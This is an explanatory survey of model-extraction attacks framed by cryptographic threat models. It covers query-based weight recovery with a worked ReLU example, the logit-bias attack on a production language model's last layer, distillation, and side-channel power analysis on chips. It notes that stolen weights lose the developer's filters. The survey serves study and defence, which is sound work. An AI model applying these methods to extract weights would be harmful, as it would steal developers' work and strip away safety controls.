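# What Access to Model Weights Lets an Attacker Do: Cryptographic Threat Models Applied to AI

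## Black-box, gray-box and white-box access: from ciphers to AI models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and what the attacker can see and do. Cryptographers sort attackers into three broad kinds by their access to the system. An attacker with black-box access can only choose inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access adds partial information about the computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. An attacker with white-box access has the full implementation and can read, run and alter it.

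Security researchers now use the same terms for artificial intelligence, because AI developers differ in how much access they give to their models. Some keep a model on their own servers and answer queries over the internet, while others publish the whole model as a file anyone can download. The terms transfer easily, but cryptographers developed them for ciphers, and some of what holds for a cipher does not hold for a model.

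### How cryptographers state a security claim

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. One version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used worldwide, has a key of 128 random bits, which allows 2^128 possible keys. Everything else about AES is public. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in an 1883 article on military ciphers. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reasons for this are largely practical. A design that many people build, install and use will probably leak eventually, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A short key is easier to guard and to change.

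A system such as a cipher is secure only relative to a model that specifies the attacker's goal and resources (Joye, 2008, *On White-Box Cryptography*). Cryptographers usually write such a model as a game. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes a form in which an honest party, called the challenger, runs the system and an adversary interacts with it under stated rules. The definition specifies an event that counts as a win for the adversary and a target probability, often 0 or 1/2. The system is secure if every efficient adversary's chance of winning stays extremely close to that target.

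One standard game tests whether a ciphertext gives away anything about its contents. The adversary picks two messages, m₀ and m₁. The challenger flips a coin to get a bit b, encrypts m_b and hands over the ciphertext. The adversary then outputs a guess b̂ at which message it was. The adversary's advantage is

|Pr[b̂ = b] − 1/2|,

which is zero for someone guessing blindly. The adversary wrote both messages and still has to do noticeably better than a coin toss, so a cipher that survives this game hides a good deal.

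"Efficient" and "extremely close" have exact meanings that depend on a security parameter n, a number that sets the strength of the system and usually the length of its keys. An efficient adversary runs in time bounded by a polynomial in n. "Extremely close" means that the adversary's advantage is negligible, so for every constant c it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n grows. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not. In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2017) suggest 10,000 computers running in parallel for ten years as a practical upper limit on what a patient and well-funded adversary could compute.

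### Three attackers against one cipher

Key recovery is an even simpler game. The challenger draws a key at random, and the adversary gets some form of access to the cipher running under that key. The adversary wins by naming the key. A single blind guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2^−128. The three threat models differ in what access the adversary gets before guessing.

In the black-box version, the adversary gets an oracle, a device that answers queries to a function without showing how it computes the answers. *Formal Models for Cryptography* suggests picturing tamper-proof hardware that the adversary can send inputs to but cannot open. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary submits messages and receives their encryptions. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can also have ciphertexts decrypted. An adaptive adversary chooses each query based on earlier answers.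 Few real eavesdroppers have this much access, but cryptographers assume it because a cipher that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one.

The gray-box model accounts for the fact that a real cipher runs on a physical device. The usual example is a smart card, which contains a secret key and leaves the issuer's control once a customer has it. The holder can time the card's operations, measure its power consumption or electromagnetic radiation, or disturb it and study the faulty results. Cryptographers call these measurements side channels. They are dangerous because they let an attacker test small parts of the key separately. For example, if the power drawn at one step depends on a single byte of an AES key, the attacker can check guesses at that byte alone. Testing all 16 bytes of a 128-bit key this way takes at most 4,096 guesses (16 × 256), compared with up to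 2^128 for a brute-force search with black-box access.

The white-box model came from the business of selling digital films, music and books. Chow, Eisen and colleagues worked at the Canadian company Cloakware on software that decrypts such content on the customer's own machine, where the paying customer may be the attacker. Their 2002 paper, *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, assumes that hostile software with full privileges shares the machine with the cipher, can watch it run with the real key in place, and can see and change every internal detail. Such an attacker can study the program's logic, record every memory address and value during a run, redirect execution and inject faults, according to *On the Practical Security of White-Box Cryptography* (Wang, 2020). The attacker's measurements also lack the physical noise that hampers an attack on a smart card.

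Such an attacker hardly needs cryptanalysis against an ordinary implementation, because the key has to be in memory when it is used and a debugger will show it. Chow and colleagues observe that the advertised strength of 2^128 operations then drops to essentially zero.

Chow and colleagues argue that an attacker who can already run the decryption software still has reason to extract the key. One customer misusing one machine does limited damage, but a published key defeats the protection on every machine. Even if the key stays hidden, the attacker can copy the whole program and use it as a private oracle, which cryptographers call code lifting.

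White-box access does not defeat every possible implementation. A programmer could replace AES under a fixed key with one table listing the ciphertext for every possible plaintext. Reading the entire table would reveal nothing that queries could not. Chow and colleagues calculated that the table would take up about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes. They tried to approximate it with a network of small, scrambled tables, but others later broke that design. They already knew of a proof that no method can hide the workings of every program as well as the full table would hide those of AES.

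### What an attacker finds in an AI model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the model's output for each input. We can write the model as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. The architecture is the set of operations f performs and their order. Models with the same architecture differ mainly in their weights, which are the product of expensive training.

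Inference means running the finished model on an input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token i, it computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), uses them to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A user of a chat service sees only the resulting tokens, while the logits and everything computed before them stay on the server.

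A loss function L measures how far the model's output is from the output the trainer wants. The gradient of L with respect to the weights θ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training uses this gradient to repeatedly move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Similarly, the gradient with respect to the input x shows which changes to the input would push the output towards a chosen result. Computing either gradient exactly requires the weights and the intermediate values of the computation, so someone without access to these can only estimate it.

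Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and customers use it to adapt a model to a trade or a house style. It costs far less than the original training because it starts from weights that already encode most of what the model can do.

A safeguard is training or an added component meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards consist of fine-tuning that makes refusals likely, and this training is stored in the weights. Others are separate from the weights, such as standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text, or filters that screen requests and answers. An attacker who copies the weights therefore gets a model with the fine-tuning but without the instructions or filters.

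### Where deployed models fall on the scale

A public chat service is closest to a black box. Users submit text and read the reply. They are usually querying the model together with its filters and standing instructions, and they cannot always tell from outside which part produced a refusal.

Services for programmers often reveal more than a chat window does. Some return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities given to candidate tokens, and some let the customer add a bias to chosen logits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes these differences but classifies all of this as query access. In cryptographic terms it is closer to gray-box access, because the customer sees numbers from inside the computation.

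A fine-tuning service is harder to classify. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a variant of the model on its own servers, and the customer queries the variant. Vassilev and colleagues group this with openly published weights under the heading "model control", since in both cases an outsider changes the weights. But the fine-tuning customer never sees the weights, and the developer can inspect the training examples and log the queries. The scale from black-box to white-box access has no category for someone who can partly modify the weights but can't read them, so gray-box is the closest fit.

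A model that runs on a user's own phone or laptop resembles the film player of 2002, because the owner of the device is the potential attacker. Even if the developer ships the weights encrypted, the device must decrypt them to run the model. A determined owner has white-box access if ordinary software does this, but only side channels if a sealed part of the processor does it, as with a smart card.

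Openly released weights give everyone white-box access, and stolen weights give the thief much the same access. The research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two other requirements for using a stolen model. The thief needs computing power for inference, which RAND estimated to cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and perhaps two, in which a model that ranked among the best of its day leaked irretrievably.

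| Operation | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Yes, within the owner's limits | Yes, within the owner's limits | Yes, without limits |
| Observe leakage | No | Some: timing, power use or internal scores | Every intermediate value, exactly |
| Read the weights | No | No | Yes |
| Run privately | No | Only on a sealed device in the attacker's hands | Yes |
| Modify the weights | No | Only through a fine-tuning service | Yes |

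AI researchers do not all define these terms the same way. Vassilev and colleagues define the levels by what the attacker knows, and their white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model. An attacker who has the weights but not the data is gray-box in their scheme, so most people who download an open model have only gray-box access, even though they can read, run and alter the whole model. The cryptographic definition, which is based on whether the attacker holds the implementation, fits questions about released weights better.

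### Where the analogy is weak

The secret in a cipher is its key. A 16-byte AES key has no structure and costs nothing to produce, and an owner who suspects a leak can generate another. By the time RAND wrote, the weights of a leading model were estimated to run to terabytes, and training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Size helps the defender a little, because terabytes are harder to smuggle out unnoticed than a key. But Kerckhoffs wanted the secret to be the part that is easiest to replace, and in an AI model it is close to the most expensive. A stolen copy also keeps working just as well after the owner trains a successor.

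The other half of Kerckhoffs's advice, not to depend on a secret design, applies better to AI models. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to keep secret than its weights, since many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A developer would be unwise to assume that an attacker doesn't know the architecture.

A cipher's function is public and only its key is hidden, so the answers to queries are of little interest in themselves. A model's function is what its owner sells, and every answer is a small sample of it. Someone who collects enough answers may build a useful imitation without recovering any weight. For the same reason, a thief who copies a model may want nothing more than a working copy, whereas code lifting against a cipher is a way around its main defence.

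Sometimes the developer wants to withhold a capability, such as skill at finding software flaws, or a behaviour that the safeguards suppress. It is hard to define a security game for either. In key recovery, the attacker either has the key or doesn't, and the target probability follows from the key's length. Whether a model "gave dangerous help" is a matter of judgement and degree, with no natural target probability. Proofs of the cryptographic kind are therefore rare. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences in the field as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without a mathematical guarantee.

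### Secrecy, integrity and control of use

Arguments about protecting a model often run together goals that can succeed or fail separately.

Secrecy means that outsiders do not learn a model's weights, architecture or training data. Vassilev and colleagues call a breach of secrecy a privacy compromise. Of their examples, the most relevant here is extraction, which means using limited access to recover a model's weights or build a copy that behaves like the model.

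Integrity means that the model does the job its operator and users rely on, even when an opponent supplies the input. An adversarial input is designed to make a model err or break its rules. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that image classifiers labeled as speed limit signs. An opponent can also attack integrity by tampering with the weights before someone else runs them. To do this, the opponent must either alter the victim's copy or induce the victim to use an altered download.

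Control of use means that people with access, including paying customers, cannot obtain the kinds of help the owner has ruled out. Vassilev and colleagues added this category specifically for generative models, calling it "misuse enablement". A user whose prompts get a forbidden answer from a chat service has defeated control of use but may have learned nothing about the weights.

In content protection, the film company kept the key secret only to control who could watch. Similarly, as long as an AI model's weights stay on the developer's servers, every request has to pass the developer's filters. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses both secrecy and control over the stolen copy. A developer that releases the weights openly gives up secrecy deliberately, and RAND excludes such models from its analysis because it sees no remaining value in securing particular copies. The developer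 may still want the built-in refusals to hold, and the people who deploy the model still need it to resist adversarial inputs.

The distinction matters for any scheme to release a model that people can run but not read. Even if the scheme hid the weights perfectly, anyone with the file could query the model without limit or monitoring. Control over its use would then depend on how well the safeguards inside the file withstood those queries.

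## What an attacker learns from queries alone

A developer who keeps a model on a server still has to send out answers, and every answer depends on the weights. In black-box extraction, an attacker uses those answers to recover the weights or build a substitute for them. The difficulty depends largely on how close a copy the attacker wants.

### Exact weights, equal outputs or a useful imitation

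The most ambitious attacker wants the exact weights, but for many kinds of network, queries alone cannot reveal them, according to a taxonomy of extraction attacks in *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on inducing hardware faults. Different weights can define the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, so no experiment on the outputs could tell the two versions apart. Cryptanalysts therefore aim for an equivalent network, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*.

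An equivalent network gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Computers round numbers, so in practice the definition needs some tolerance. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr_{x∈S}[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

When δ is zero, the outputs never differ by more than ε anywhere in S.

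A less demanding attacker only wants a model that does the same job about as well. This copy can make different mistakes from the original, or fewer. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) links the kind of copy to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while someone who wants to study the original in order to attack it cares about fidelity, meaning agreement with the original even where the original is wrong.

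High agreement on a test set is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks can agree on their predictions without having the same parameters (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, *Extraction meets Distillation*, 2026).

### Reading weights from the kinks

Computer scientists have studied how to recover a network from queries since at least 1991. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that this is a cryptanalysis problem, in which the weights correspond to the key and the attacker mounts a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers spent decades learning to build ciphers that resist such attacks, while engineers build neural networks for accuracy, so the three researchers would find it "deeply surprising" if networks were also resistant.

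Their attack works on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so as an input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off, which produces a kink in the graph.

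Suppose the server runs this network, with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 4) − 2·max(0, x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) + 5.

The attacker knows the general form but none of the nine numbers.

The attacker starts by holding x₂ at 0 and varying x₁. Two nearby queries give the slope at any point. The slope is 0 below x₁ = −1, then −2 up to x₁ = 2, and 4 after that. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, there is a kink between them, and repeatedly halving the interval finds it. This search finds kinks at (−1, 0) and (2, 0).

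Next, the attacker measures how much the slope changes at each kink when crossing it in different directions.

| Kink | Change along x₁ | Change along x₂ | Change along the diagonal (1, 1) | Ratio of the neuron's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 : 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | −6 | −4 | 1 : −3 |

Around (2, 0) the second neuron is on and adds the same slope on both sides of the kink, so it cancels when one side's slope is subtracted from the other's. The remaining change comes from the first neuron and is 3 × 2 along x₁ and 3 × 1 along x₂. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown factor of 3. These changes give only the sizes of the weights, but the change along the diagonal shows whether their signs match. At (2, 0) the diagonal change is the sum of the other two, so the signs are the same. At (−1, 0) the sum is −8 but the diagonal change is −4, so the signs are opposite.

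A neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero at its kink, so the attacker can solve for the bias from the weights and the kink's location. The first neuron, with weights (2, 1), must have a bias of −4, and the second, with weights (1, −3), must have a bias of 1.

The overall scale of each neuron's weights remains unknown, but the attacker doesn't need it, because 6·max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2) is the same function as 3·max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 4). The overall sign matters because it determines on which side of the kink the neuron is active. To find the sign, the attacker moves from the kink in a direction that leaves the other neuron's sum unchanged. For the first neuron that direction is (3, 1). The output is −1 at the kink, 20 one step forward at (5, 1), and still −1 one step back at (−1, −1). The neuron must be off on the side where the output didn't change, so its weights are (2, 1) and not (−2,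 −1). The same test gives the second neuron's sign. The slope changes then give the outgoing weights, 6/2 = 3 and −2/1 = −2, and the answer to any single query gives the final constant, 5.

For a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its effect and treats the second layer as the new first one. But a search along a line finds kinks from every layer at once. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov sort them by repeating the measurement at many kinks, since only first-layer neurons yield the same weights each time. About half the neurons in a layer are off for any given input, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to merge partial results. Errors also grow with depth. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to ruin the third, so the attack needed an extra step to refine each layer before moving on.

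### Deeper networks and less informative answers

The largest network in the 2020 experiments classified handwritten digits and had 100,480 parameters (weights and biases) in a single hidden layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted it in under an hour with about 3 million (2^21.5) queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2^−25. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries.

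They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and sees the complete numerical output. They also assumed a single output number, 64-bit arithmetic and ReLU neurons, but considered only the ReLU assumption essential. In general, their method for finding the signs took time exponential in the number of neurons.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) reduced the time needed to extract a network's weights to polynomial, and applied its techniques to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Complete extraction of a deep network came later. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis et al., 2025) found that weaknesses in the standard approach had kept attackers from recovering weights beyond the third hidden layer, and fixed enough of these to extract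 networks of significant depth in polynomial time. Rounding errors are the main remaining limit.

*Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation* (Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang, 2020) considers a deep ReLU network with n inputs and k independent rows of weights in its first layer. It proves that, under mild conditions, on the order of kn·log k queries reveal at least half of the independent input directions to which that layer responds. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance, which may make them harder to detect. A later section covers a more general theorem relating the number of queries to extraction.

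Keeping the architecture secret does not offer much protection either. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess the width of each layer, counting up from one neuron until certain measurements drop by several orders of magnitude, which happens when the guess is right or one too high. They recovered both the architecture and weights of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using about 8 million queries and 44 minutes. For three smaller networks, they gave one version of the attack the correct signs instead of having it find them.

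Hiding the numerical output makes extraction much harder. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the winning class, such as "dog" or "cat". The attacker can't measure slopes, but can still find the boundary where the answer flips by searching between two inputs with different labels. That boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever it crosses the switching point of a neuron, so the attacker can use the bends in place of the kinks. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence this way, though finding the signs again took exponential time. Carlini and others published a polynomial-time method in 2025, but on trained networks they tested the sign-finding step with white-box access. Their later black-box demonstration used an artificial network whose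 specially arranged weights made the signs much easier to find.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks from labels alone. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, with roughly 14,000 parameters each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never on, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, not images of digits or clothing, so the figures do not directly measure agreement in ordinary use. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries and the larger ones about 106 billion, or around 7.5 million per parameter, compared with about 30 per parameter in the 2020 attack on the digit classifier. The comparison is rough because the 2020 network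 had only one hidden layer. Any commercial service would probably notice 100 billion queries from one customer.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives five reasons why the existing attacks could not be used on language models. Language models accept tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot change an input slightly to measure a slope. They use smoother functions than ReLUs and contain components that the attacks could not handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger than the earlier targets, and the services that run them return numbers with limited precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks also do not apply to its larger convolutional image networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.

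Later work has overcome some of these barriers. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of similar blocks, each containing an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered all the effective weights of one complete block with up to 1.05 million parameters. Their attack first determines the combined effect of the attention step, then recovers the feed-forward network, then separates the individual parts of the attention step, and finally adjusts everything to fit the observed outputs. It works on the smooth functions that modern models use, and in 16-bit arithmetic the copy's relative error stayed below 1%.

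The attacker in this experiment has far more access than a customer of a chat service. Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker can feed the block arbitrary vectors in place of tokens and see its whole output vector. A deployed language model has many blocks in sequence, and its users see neither kind of vector.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest target described here | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
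| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Full numerical output | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | About 3 million |
| Shen and colleagues | Full numerical output, architecture unknown | 2 hidden layers, about 55,000 parameters | About 8 million |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | 6 hidden layers, about 14,000 parameters | About 106 billion |
| Zheng and colleagues | Full output vector, with any vectors as input | 1 transformer block, about 1.05 million parameters | 0.26–0.47 per parameter |

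### The last layer of a production language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues got around these barriers by starting from the other end of the model and taking only its last layer. A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h internal numbers, g(p), where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

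z = W·g(p).

The vocabulary size l is much larger than the hidden width h. In the LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192. Every logit vector is a combination of the same h columns of the output matrix W. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each query would return a logit vector of five numbers, but the third vector would be a combination of the first two.

An attacker can find a model's hidden width, h, by collecting logit vectors for many random prompts. Stack n of the vectors in a matrix Q. Its rank, the number of linearly independent vectors in it, rises with each new query until it reaches h and then stops. Because rounding introduces small errors, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues estimate the rank by computing the singular values of Q, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction, and looking for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an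 open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at 2,048. The estimate was off by at most one for five of six open models. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation gives the last layer as W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. For any invertible G, a model with last layer W·G and internal numbers G⁻¹·g(p) would produce the same logits, so an attacker cannot determine W from the logits alone.

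Commercial services did not return complete logit vectors, but some came close. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen logits. A large bias B pushes an unlikely token i into the top five. If y denotes the reported log probabilities and R is a token that is already likely, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each query reveals four logits relative to R, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Further techniques reduced the number of queries needed.

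With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the attack on five of its models. Recovering the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, whose hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding only the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models, but estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

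OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Providers could remove the bias option, but customers use it to control a model's output. Forbidding the use of biases and log probabilities in the same query makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Hiding log probabilities does not stop it, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token. The best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities are available. A provider could also add fake dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

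The stolen layer, W, is a small part of a large model and would make up about 0.4% of the weights in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers beneath it, and no immediate practical consequences. Still, the attack was the first to steal precise internal information from a deployed transformer, and the attacker needed little more than an ordinary customer account.

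### Distillation: training a copy on the answers

An attacker who only wants a useful imitation can ignore the model's internals and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The attacker sends inputs x₁, …, xₙ to the service, records the answers y₁, …, yₙ, and trains a surrogate model f_φ to make the total loss Σ L(f_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) small. With a language model, the attacker can collect prompts and replies and fine-tune an existing model on them. Log probabilities give more information per query, but plain text is enough.

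This method works on much larger models than the cryptanalytic attacks do, and it does not depend on the target's architecture. Jagielski and colleagues used it against an image model that had several million parameters and had been trained on a billion images. With the model's answers, they cut their own model's error rate by 10%.

They also explain that a surrogate does not match its target exactly because training involves random choices, and even the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can vary. Two runs on the same data therefore end with different weights. However, their direct extraction attack on a smaller network produced a copy that agreed with the original on every test input.

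Distillation is also harder to defend against, because it needs only the answers that a provider must give its customers, whereas the attack on the last layer depended on an optional feature that providers could restrict. A provider might notice a search for kinks, which requires many unnatural inputs that differ by tiny amounts, but an imitator's best queries are the ones that real customers send. A provider can limit the number of queries per account or look for suspicious patterns, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues note that attackers can often defeat the published detection methods. They leave open whether stealing precise weights is more dangerous to developers than distillation.

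An attacker who successfully distills a model gains white-box access only to the surrogate, whose internal computations may differ greatly from the original's. The surrogate's abilities depend on the model the attacker started from and on what the queries covered. The attacker cannot be sure that the two models agree on unusual inputs, including any that trigger rare behaviour in the original.

The attacker's training data also passes through the service's safeguards. If the service refuses a request, the attacker gets a refusal to train on instead of the answer. Someone who steals the original weights gets everything the developer's training put into them, including abilities the service never displayed.

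## What partial access adds: side channels, detailed outputs and fine-tuning services

Gray-box attackers have more information about a model than a customer who sees only its answers, but less than a thief who holds the weights. One may hold a probe over the chip that runs the model, another may know which public model the developer started from, and another may pay the developer to fine-tune the model. These attackers learn different things and need very different resources.

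### Confirming one weight at a time

The power a chip draws depends slightly on the data it processes. A common approximation, the Hamming-weight model, assumes that power rises with the number of 1s in the binary value the chip is storing. An attacker who knows the input x and guesses the weight w can compute the product w·x, count its 1s and predict the power. In correlation power analysis, the attacker records the chip's power during runs on many inputs, with each recording called a trace. The attacker then predicts the power for every candidate weight and picks the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the traces. The method also works with recordings of electromagnetic radiation.

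Suppose a weight is 3, 5 or 9, and the attacker measures the power while the chip multiplies it by four known inputs.

| Input | Measured power | 1s in the product if w = 3 | If w = 5 | If w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Correlation with power | | −0.09 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The weight is almost certainly 5. Real measurements are much noisier, so attackers may need thousands or millions of traces.

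The chip adds up a neuron's products one at a time and stores each running total, zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢ·xᵢ. Once the attacker knows the first weight, the only unknown in the next total is the second weight. As with the bytes of an AES key, the number of guesses therefore grows with the sum of the possibilities, not their product. For a layer of 288 weights of 8 bits each, the attacker makes at most 288 × 256 = 73,728 guesses. Guessing all the weights together would involve 256^288 combinations, a number with 694 digits. After finishing a layer, the attacker can compute its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer.

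### What the experiments recovered

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) opened the packaging of an 8-bit microcontroller and held an electromagnetic probe over the chip while it ran small networks. They assumed that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and searched in steps of 0.01, which left 1,000 candidates. They needed about 1,000 electromagnetic traces to identify the right one, and twice as many on a 32-bit Arm chip. The traces also revealed the architecture. The researchers could count the neurons by eye and identify the function each neuron applied from how long it took, since a ReLU took about 6 microseconds and a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) more than 800.

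In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error that small would make a cipher key useless, but it hardly affects a network. The team later copied a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The copy classified 98.15% of test images correctly, compared with 98.16% for the original.

Later attacks targeted faster, more specialized chips. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack to recover the architecture of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices. Each layer had 5,530 possible configurations. The attack runs the candidates for one layer on the same device, records the radiation and finds the closest match to the target's trace before moving on to the next layer. Two layers therefore take 11,060 comparisons instead of about 31 million. Across 18 image-processing models with 28 to 242 layers,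 the attack got 99.91% of the layer settings right on average. It took about three hours per layer, or a month for the largest model.

NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* announced that the technique had recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. This overstates the result, because the attack recovered the model's architecture but no weights, and an architecture without weights is an untrained model. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia and Xiao, 2021) also recovered detailed architectures with much cheaper equipment, a $3 sensor on the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU).

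Weights are harder to read from a GPU, because it runs many calculations at once and each adds noise to the others. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extracted weights from layers of an image classifier on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The attacker needs physical access, knowledge of the architecture and an identical device to practise on. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the team recorded about 15 million traces over ten days for the older board. Each weight then took about six minutes to compute. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work.

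In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of traces from millions to between 100,000 and 300,000 on average by modelling the combined power use of 32 threads that run together. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a newer Jetson board. The board's tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, made the attack harder because each stored result depended on four weights. Guessing four 8-bit weights together means testing about 4.3 billion combinations, compared with 1,024 guesses if each weight can be tested separately. The researchers avoided this by choosing inputs in which three of the four numbers were zero. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes the same difficulty on other chips, where the attacker has to guess all the weights that the chip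 processes together or place a probe close enough to measure individual units.

Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered every bit of a 32-bit weight on an Arm microcontroller. They first recorded 50,000 runs with known weights to learn how the chip's power use depended on its data. With that profile, they could find the unknown weight 99% of the time from 171 power traces. However, this weight was the first of only 67 in the network, and the attacker chose the number that the chip multiplied it by. The researchers also built the profile on the board they attacked, which is easier than profiling one device and attacking another.

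### Depth, rounding and noise

Batina and colleagues concluded that the work their attack requires grows linearly with the size of the network. The number of guesses does, but the number of traces needed to tell good guesses from bad ones can grow much faster. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, whose authors include three members of the BarraCUDA team, tested this in a simulation that gave the attacker noise-free measurements. Fewer than ten traces were enough to recover a complete AES key. For an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, some weights were still wrong after 150,000 traces.

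One reason is rounding. Networks often use 16-bit numbers, which are spaced about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. If a running total is 8, adding either 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which one the chip added. Running totals tend to grow as the chip works through a neuron's inputs, which makes the later weights harder to recover. The other reason is that a classifier gradually discards information about its input. Values in the deep layers vary less from one image to the next, and the attacker needs that variation to find correlations. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data thoroughly, so an attacker can soon detect a wrong guess at part of the key.

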